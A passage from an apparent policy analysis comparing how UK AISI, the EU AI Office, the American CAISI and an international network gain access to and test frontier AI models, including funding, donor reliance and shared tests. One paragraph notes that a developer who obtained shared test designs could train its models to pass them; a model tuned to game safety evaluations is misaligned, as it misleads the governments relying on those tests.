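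The EU is a more useful comparison for judging the effect of legal power. Its AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025 and has been able to demand access to models since August 2026, but it has not announced an inspection. UK AISI has no such power, yet it published two major sets of findings in two days. This supports the view that a right of access achieves little until an agency has the staff and tests to use it. However, the AI Office has had this power for only four months, and it has already required more than 30 companies to answer questions that UK AISI could only have asked them to answer voluntarily.

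The British record also includes only the tests that developers allowed. If a company had refused to provide a model, or had provided one with its safeguards on, the institute might have had nothing to publish, and outsiders might never have heard about it. Money and staff therefore seem to matter most while developers cooperate, but an institute would most need legal power when a developer has something to hide. Readers can't tell from either institute's published work how often that happens.

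More public money has not ended Britain's reliance on donations either. The October budget package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits create less of a conflict of interest than they would if it tested the donors' models, but its work could still stall if a donor withdrew.

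### Pooling tests between governments

Few countries can afford an institute like Britain's. Governments have tried to share the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out good practice for evaluations. They have also run joint tests, including one in July 2025 that examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, help with fraud or pose cybersecurity threats.

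Governments can save a lot of money by sharing tests. In the earlier illustration, the staff time needed to build a network like Zero Energy cost about $583,000. If ten governments each built one and lent it to the others, each would have ten tests for the price of one. The governments would need to protect the designs, because a developer that obtained them could train its models to pass. If all ten relied on a network with a faulty setup, they might also all draw the same wrong conclusion.

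Governments share methods and findings much more readily than access to models. UK AISI's May 2026 agreement with Australia covers good practice and research findings. Its April 2024 agreement with the American institute also included sharing access to models and exchanging experts. The two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Since the American institute, now called CAISI, stopped publishing, outsiders have had much less evidence of whether the two still share access.

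If Australia wanted to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its electricity companies, it could read the British results and download Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. But it would need OpenAI's agreement to run its own test of the model without safeguards. It could ask the British government to run the test instead, but that would require time, staff and probably OpenAI's permission. Australia would then depend on the British government as well as on OpenAI.

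Relying on Britain still has advantages. UK AISI does not sell AI models, and nobody can take back software that other governments have already downloaded. Smaller states can use this software to test open-weight models without asking anyone's permission, and they can check some British findings themselves. But Britain also wants investment from AI companies, and it decides which results to share. A smaller state without its own expertise might not notice what Britain had left out.

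Relying on the American government looks riskier at present. Governments that had counted on CAISI's public reports lost them in mid-2026 and had no say. American officials can also interrupt foreign access to the models themselves. The export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, a category that includes British testers, from using two Anthropic models. Even a well-funded institute in London may therefore need the consent of both a company and the American government to test a model.

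The EU offers a stronger kind of pooling. Its AI Office can demand access on behalf of 27 countries, most of which could put little pressure on a frontier developer by themselves. A small member such as Estonia depends on officials in Brussels to use that power well. But unlike a country that relies on the British or American institute, it has a representative on the board that the Office must consult before evaluating a model.
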